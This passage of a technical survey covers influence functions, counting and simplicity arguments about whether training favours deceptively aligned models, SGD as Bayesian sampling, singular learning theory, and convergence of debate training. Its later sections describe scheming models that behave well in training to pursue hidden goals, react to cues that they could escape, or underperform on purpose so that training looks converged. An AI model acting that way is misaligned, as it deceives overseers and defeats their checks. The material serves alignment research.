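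### Adapters, optimisers and prompts

The theorem describes a plain gradient step on all the weights, yet several experiments failed to find transfer under those conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer depended on the size of the LoRA correction and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer from fine-tuning all the weights in three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and no transfer with plain SGD.

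Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain SGD, though SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. Transfer therefore requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser. The earlier failures may be due to the learning rate or the amount of data. The theorem doesn't rule out such failures, because it doesn't give the size of the effect.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. With one LoRA setting, the model mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt and 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default prompt. A safety test that used only the default prompt would have missed the trait.

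### Influence functions

If a model gives a dangerous answer, a developer may want to know which training examples are responsible. Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long. The influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates the result of such retraining from the trained model alone.

Let θ* minimise the average loss over N examples, and let H be the Hessian of that average loss at θ*. Now reduce the weight of one example z by a small amount ε. The new minimum satisfies

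∇L(θ) − ε∇ℓ(θ; z) = 0

where ℓ(θ; z) is the loss on z. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H dθ/dε = ∇ℓ(θ*; z). Removing the example completely corresponds to ε = 1/N, so the estimated weights without it are

θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*; z)

An analyst estimates the effect on a measured quantity, such as the model's loss on a particular question, by taking the inner product of this change with that quantity's gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies this approach to language models.

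The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that H is invertible, and that a change of 1/N is small enough for a linear approximation. It has no term for when the model saw the example, so it gives the same answer for every data order.

The average of ten numbers is a simple test of the influence-function formula. Suppose their mean is 2 and one of them is 12. The mean minimises the average of ½(θ − x)², so the Hessian H is 1, and the gradient for the value 12 is 2 − 12 = −10. The formula predicts that removing this value shifts the mean by −10/10 = −1.0. The other nine numbers add up to 8, so their mean is 0.89 and the true shift is −1.11.

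The formula underestimates the shift because it treats the curvature as fixed, whereas removing one of the ten numbers also removes a tenth of the curvature. With a thousand numbers, the error from removing one would be only about 0.1 per cent. But removing half of the numbers would shift the mean by twice the predicted amount, however many there were. The formula is therefore less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a whole category of training data than that of removing a single document.

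### What influence functions measure in real networks

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) studied why influence functions often fail to predict the result of retraining a neural network. One reason is that the formula describes a small move from the current weights, but a network's loss has many minima, so retraining from scratch can end at very different weights. Analysts also add a damping term to the Hessian H so that they can invert it, which in effect penalises moving away from the current weights. Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so retraining changes the model partly by continuing to fit the other examples.

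Bae and colleagues found that these three differences mattered more than the straight-line approximation or numerical errors in inverting H. They proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, an experimenter starts from the trained model and raises its loss on the chosen example, while penalising changes to its predictions on the training data and to its weights. In effect, this measures how the model would change if it briefly unlearned one example and otherwise stayed as it was.

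The table compares influence estimates with three kinds of actual training on handwritten digits. Each value is the correlation between the estimated and measured changes in test loss from removing one example.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained weights | Bae and colleagues' target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
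| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples in each setting, so correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 could easily be due to chance. But the estimates clearly matched the new target well and predicted the results of retraining poorly. They matched the target less closely in how they ranked the examples, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 for LeNet. The linearisation error shrank in wider networks, as expected from the kernel regime, and grew sharply when Bae and colleagues removed more examples.

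*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly argues that influence functions can predict the effect of fine-tuning on a slightly changed loss, but only for a limited time. They can still help find mislabelled or unusually influential examples, since that doesn't require knowing exactly what retraining would produce.

### Following the training path

A different approach drops the assumption of a minimum and follows the example's effect through the training run. Take one weight with curvature h, trained by full-batch gradient descent, and let g be the example's gradient, treated as constant. Leaving the example out of one step changes the weight by ηg/N, and each later step multiplies that change by 1 − ηh. Adding up the effects over T steps gives

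(g/(Nh)) (1 − (1 − ηh)^T)

As T grows, this approaches the influence function, g/(Nh). The two can differ greatly in a short run or in a direction of low curvature. With η = 0.1, h = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the influence function is more than ten times too large.

Data order also matters again when the analysis follows the training path. With η = 0.1 and h = 1, an example used in the last step keeps its full effect on the final weight, while one used 20 steps earlier keeps only 12 per cent. In a full network, the factor 1 − ηh becomes a product of matrices, one for each later step, and momentum changes it further. Computing this product exactly for a full pretraining run would take a very large amount of computation, so practical methods simplify it. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up inner products of gradients at saved checkpoints and ignores how later steps alter each change. Nishida and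 colleagues' 2026 method, described earlier, is a more recent example.

Even an exact calculation along the path would be a first-order estimate around one run. Changing a single weight early in training can lead a network to a different solution, so removing an example early could do the same. An analyst can instead study an example's average effect across many seeds, but measuring this by retraining is impractical for single examples. In Kim and colleagues' language models, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across seeds. If removing one document raised the loss by 0.0001, an experimenter would need about 105,000 runs with the document and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

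Averaging influence estimates over a few independently trained models takes far less compute and makes the estimates less dependent on the random seed. But the average describes the training procedure rather than any one model. When a released model gives a dangerous answer, an influence estimate for that model can suggest which documents to examine. A developer still has to retrain without those documents, preferably with several seeds, to find out whether leaving them out would have prevented the answer.

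## Arguments about whether training favours deceptive models

A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. During training it would act just like an honest model, so researchers have used theories of training to estimate which kind is more likely. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, puts the probability of deceptive alignment at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that is trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that such behaviour will arise spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less.

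### Deceptive alignment and path dependence

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, distinguishes deceptive alignment from ordinary dishonesty. For example, a language model may reproduce a common programming bug even though it could write the correct code, but it has no hidden purpose. Carlsmith calls deceptive alignment "scheming" and lists three requirements for it. The model must understand its own training, care about outcomes beyond the episode (the period over which training rewards it), and seek reward now as a way to gain power later.

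Training is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the route it takes through the space of possible weights. When path dependence is high, early events affect which model emerges, whereas when it is low, similar runs all end at much the same simple solution. Hubinger cites the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, which generalised very differently from one another, as evidence for high path dependence. The evidence Hubinger cites for low path dependence is grokking, in which a network does poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settles on an exact method.

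Carlsmith points out that different random seeds could produce different networks even if the path training takes doesn't matter. Picking a well-fitting network at random, without training, would also give a different network each time. The path matters only if gradual training reaches some networks more or less often than random picking would.

### The counting argument

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then without a strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Carlsmith sets out the version for deceptive models in four steps:

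1. Honest models that do well in training need fairly specific goals. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, the model must value those coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
2. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because good behaviour in training would help it reach that goal later.
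3. More deceptive models than non-deceptive ones therefore do well in training.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a deceptive model.

The second step assumes that deception is a good strategy for almost any long-term goal. Carlsmith is unsure, because training might keep changing the model's goals despite its good behaviour, or the model might never get a good chance to act on them.

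The fourth step needs a rule for turning counts of models into probabilities. In the strict version, every model that does well is equally likely. Carlsmith doubts this rule. By analogy, even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a person who prefers Mexican food may well choose Mexican. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to deception justify taking it seriously unless someone has a strong reason to think that training avoids it.

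Hubinger bases a counting argument on simplicity. If the weights are a string of bits, a description that fixes k bits and leaves the rest free covers a fraction 2^(−k) of all possible strings. Simpler models fix fewer bits, so they take up more of the space. Hubinger imagines a model made of knowledge about the world, a planning method and a goal, and assumes that honest and deceptive models differ only in their goals. An honest model's goal has to specify what the developers want, whereas a deceptive model can have the simplest long-term goal available. If the honest goal takes 110 bits and the deceptive one takes 10, deceptive settings of the weights outnumber honest ones by 2^100 to 1.

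Carlsmith expects a much smaller difference. Any capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values anyway, so its goal only has to point to one of them. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits. A deceptive model also has to do extra reasoning about when to behave well, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Hubinger agrees that deceptive models are slower, but expects this to matter little, because developers build larger models so that they can use more computation.

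Even a ratio of 2^100 need not be decisive. Carlsmith notes that if each training step can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome it. But this works only if something in training distinguishes honest models from deceptive ones. Under ideal Bayesian updating, the odds of deception are

(V_D/V_H) exp(−NΔ)

where V_D and V_H are the shares of weight space that well-performing deceptive and honest models occupy, N is the number of training examples, and Δ is the deceptive model's extra loss per example. Since 2^100 is about e^69, an extra loss of one millionth per token would cancel the ratio after about 69 million tokens. Olmo 3 32B saw 5.5 trillion. If the extra loss is exactly zero, no amount of data changes the odds.

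### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks can't generalise. They describe an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function that gets the 992 examples right can give any answer to the other problems, so almost every such function gets almost every new problem wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would never learn to add, yet trained networks generalise.

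Some networks fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such "poisoned" networks by rewarding networks for mistakes on held-out data. Ordinary training avoids them, even though they often lie close to the networks it finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides the possibilities. For instance, dividing the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of one half.

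Hubinger and others replied that the argument should count weight settings instead of functions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has 20 bits. A general rule uses 5 of them and ignores the other 15, so 32,768 programs compute it. A program that memorises uses 12 bits to store the training data and 8 to set its answers on new inputs, so there are 256 such programs, each computing a different function. The memorising functions therefore outnumber the general rule by 256 to 1, but the programs that compute the general rule outnumber those that memorise by 128 to 1.

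The overfitting example therefore refutes counting by function, but not counting by weight setting. However, defending the revised argument requires comparing how much of weight space deceptive and honest models occupy. A list of possible goals doesn't show this, and nobody appears to have measured it.

Carlsmith also replied that networks' success at generalising shows that training favours some models over others, but not that it disfavours deceptive ones. The critic has to identify a property that training favours and show that deceptive models lack it. If that property is simplicity, the question is again whether deceptive models are simpler.

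Belrose and Pope do offer a candidate, which is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a deceptive model has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest that it could escape. In the kernel regime, this preference follows from the eigenvalues of the NTK, which for common kernels are largest for smooth patterns. But a network that learns features can develop one that indicates whether someone is testing it. Its behaviour could then vary smoothly with that feature while changing abruptly with the text. Chat models already answer one request and refuse another that differs by only a few words.

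In Hubinger's simplified model, training produces a planner with a separate, replaceable goal. Belrose and Pope also doubt this assumption. They expect training to produce a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, which people may or may not describe as a goal. If they are right, counting possible goals isn't a useful way to count possible networks.

### Does training sample networks at random?

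Counting weight settings gives the right probabilities only if training picks well-fitting networks roughly in proportion to their share of weight space. A Bayesian sampler does this by definition, because it draws random initial weights until it finds a network that fits the data.

In one idealised case, gradient descent provably gives the same result. If an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer trains only its output weights, by gradient flow on squared error, its final prediction follows the kernel-regime formula given earlier, in which k(x) and K hold kernel values. The kernel here is only the output-weight part of the NTK, which equals the covariance of the network's random initial outputs. Over many initialisations, the final prediction therefore has mean k(x)K⁻¹y and variance K(x, x) − k(x)K⁻¹k(x)ᵀ, exactly as in the Bayesian posterior. If the hidden weights train too, the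 NTK gains a second term that the initial covariance lacks, and the match is no longer exact.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2020) tests the idea on a range of architectures and datasets by comparing the probability that SGD finds a particular function with the probability that random sampling finds it. The two correlated "remarkably well", and random sampling also strongly favoured simple functions with low error. Smaller differences between the two depended on the training settings. The sampling probabilities came from Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks, so the comparison relied on an idealisation. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports similar agreement for networks learning a Boolean function, along with possible cases where SGD diverged from sampling.

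Mini-batch noise could also make training resemble Bayesian sampling. Suppose the noise is equally strong in every direction, with variance c per example. If the learning rate η and batch size B stay constant for long enough, the stochastic differential equation for SGD gives a probability density proportional to exp(−2BL/(ηc)), where L is the average loss. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to exp(−NL), where N is the number of training examples. The two agree only if η = 2B/(Nc), which *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) expresses as a temperature of 1.

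With a million examples, a batch size of 100 and c = 1, the required learning rate is 0.0002. At a learning rate of 0.1, the temperature is 500, so small differences in loss matter far less than in the Bayesian formula. Adding data doesn't make them matter more if the learning rate and batch size stay fixed. A tiny training penalty for deception might therefore have almost no effect, even though it would be decisive for a Bayesian sampler with enough data.

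Real training departs from this picture in other ways. Mini-batch noise varies with direction and with the weights, and a single pass over the data may end long before the distribution of weights settles. In Vyas and colleagues' single-pass experiments, noisy runs seemed to fluctuate around the path of noise-free training, which gives little support to the idea that they explore widely. Finite steps also prevent full-batch training from settling where the sharpness is well above 2/η, even if many networks in that region fit the data well.

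### Tests of the volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is a related claim that, among networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more of weight space than those that don't. If so, even a random search would usually find a network that generalises. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) supports this by showing that poisoned networks occupy much smaller volumes than the networks gradient descent finds. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which SGD behaved much like uniform sampling from the networks that fit the data.

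Other results show that the hypothesis can fail. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves this for matrix factorisation, a standard test case for theory. When the network is wide compared with its depth, gradient descent generalises but random sampling does not. Infinite-width theory also describes very wide networks best, so agreement between sampling and SGD in one wide model may not hold in another.

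Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that earlier experiments conflicted because they used datasets of different sizes. Researchers who drew random weights until a network fitted all its training data had found that such networks generalised poorly, while volume estimates made with a method from molecular physics had supported the hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues studied sizes in between, using networks with binary weights, and found that gradient learning's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

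This trend makes the sampling picture more plausible for large datasets, but binary networks are very different from language models. The tests also sort networks by their accuracy on new examples, and a deceptive model could score as well as an honest one on any ordinary test. Fully confirming the volume hypothesis would therefore still leave the ratio V_D/V_H unknown. A more relevant experiment would estimate the volumes of networks that behave identically except when a hidden trigger appears.

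### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a more precise way to compare volumes. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means more of the nearby weights fit almost as well.

The number of weights in a model doesn't determine how much of its parameter space has low loss. The network f = ab has two weights, and its squared error for a target of zero is (ab)². If both weights lie between −1 and 1, this loss is below 0.0001 over an area of about 0.22. The loss a² + b² also depends on two weights, but it is below 0.0001 over an area of only about 0.0003. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for the first loss and 1 for the second.

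For N independent training examples, the logarithm of the posterior odds of region 1 over region 2 is approximately

N(L₂ − L₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁) log N

where L₁ and L₂ are the lowest average losses in the two regions. If the losses are equal and region 1 has a λ smaller by 1, a million examples favour it by about a million to one. Suppose region 1 also has an extra loss of 0.00001 per example. It is still the favourite at a million examples, since 13.8 exceeds 10, but at ten million the loss term is 100 against 16.1, and region 2 wins. The preferred solution can therefore change as the dataset grows.

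This makes the counting argument precise. If honest and deceptive models fit equally well, the type with the smaller λ is favoured. But the formula assumes that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that the dataset is very large for a network of fixed size. The second assumption can fail because developers choose the order of their data and because, in reinforcement learning, the data change with the model.

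The evidence on whether training reaches its long-run distribution is mixed. A process that had reached it would no longer depend on its starting point. In Das and colleagues' image networks, the standard recipe removed the effect of the scale of the initial weights, but SGD at a low learning rate did not.

The theory may be more useful for monitoring training. AISI suggests tracking the learning coefficient near the current weights alongside the loss, and asks whether it could predict sudden changes in honesty. An experimenter can measure this coefficient wherever training ends up without assuming that SGD is a Bayesian sampler, although predicting which region training will reach requires that assumption or a substitute.

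### Arguments based on the path of training

If training is highly path-dependent, the number of deceptive models matters less than whether training passes near one. Hubinger imagines a model that initially wants gold coins in the current episode. Once the model understands the training process, an update that made it want gold coins for ever would immediately improve its performance, because it would then behave perfectly during training in order to collect coins later. After that, its exact goal no longer affects its behaviour in training, so training stops correcting the goal.

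Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent could give a model long-term goals. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, and it isn't clear that a model partway towards such goals would perform any better than before. Under gradient flow the loss never rises, so it would have to keep falling throughout the change. Finite steps and mini-batch noise can carry a network over a small rise in the loss, but they could just as easily move it out of deception.

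The claim that the goal then stays fixed also depends on what the model of training leaves out. Hubinger makes an exception for regularisation, which includes weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that the loss doesn't support shrinks to about 5 per cent of its size in 100,000 steps. The loss may still support having some long-term goal, since that goal motivates the good behaviour, but the goal's content could drift. Carlsmith notes that such drift would make deception less worthwhile for a model that behaves well to protect its current goal.

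Because training outcomes can depend on the random seed, a 25 per cent forecast of deception could mean that a quarter of training runs would produce a deceptive model, or that there is a one in four chance that nearly all of them would. Repeated runs could help distinguish these cases if a reliable test for deception existed. Finding no deception in ten independent runs would rule out a rate above about 26 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without deception. Yang and Park's experiments and Chang and colleagues' jailbreak tests show that models from different seeds can behave differently, but neither measured deception.

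These gaps between theory and practice weaken confident forecasts in both directions. If SGD does not approximate Bayesian sampling, a large number of possible deceptive models doesn't make deception likely, but that alone doesn't make honesty likely. If the preference for smooth functions does not prevent deception, the critics lose one of their reasons for a very low estimate, but this is not a reason to expect deception.

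### Safety proofs that assume convergence

Convergence matters even for safety methods that don't rely on predicting whether models will be deceptive. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Theorists try to show that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. AISI points out that such guarantees hold only if training converges sufficiently.

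Gradient descent may fail to converge even in a very simple game. Suppose one player adjusts x to lower the product xy while the other adjusts y to raise it. Under gradient flow, the players circle the equilibrium, x = y = 0, at a constant distance. If they instead take simultaneous steps of size η, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, they are 64 per cent further away after 100 steps. Under gradient flow, the players' average position over a full circle is the equilibrium, but developers normally release the final weights rather than an average.

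AISI asks whether learning theory can detect when a model has reached a local minimum, and whether a critical learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an honest equilibrium. Detecting a local minimum would be useful but not sufficient, because a much better strategy might exist further away. A deceptive debater might also deliberately underperform, so that training appears to have converged when it has not.

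A proof can allow for incomplete convergence if it shows how the guarantee weakens. Suppose that an opponent's best reply would gain an average of δ per question over its current play, never does worse than that play on any question, and gains at least g whenever an answer is dishonest. Then at most a fraction δ/g of the answers can be dishonest. With δ = 0.01 and g = 0.1, the bound is 10 per cent. Training can therefore look nearly finished by its average score and still leave a high rate of dishonesty.

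Training to full convergence would still leave some errors. AISI notes that some debate proofs guarantee honesty only in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. With ε = 0.001, a system that gives a million answers could be dishonest in 1,000 of them, and a deceptive model might choose the ones where dishonesty does the most harm. AISI therefore also asks researchers to find ways to limit what a system can do in those cases.
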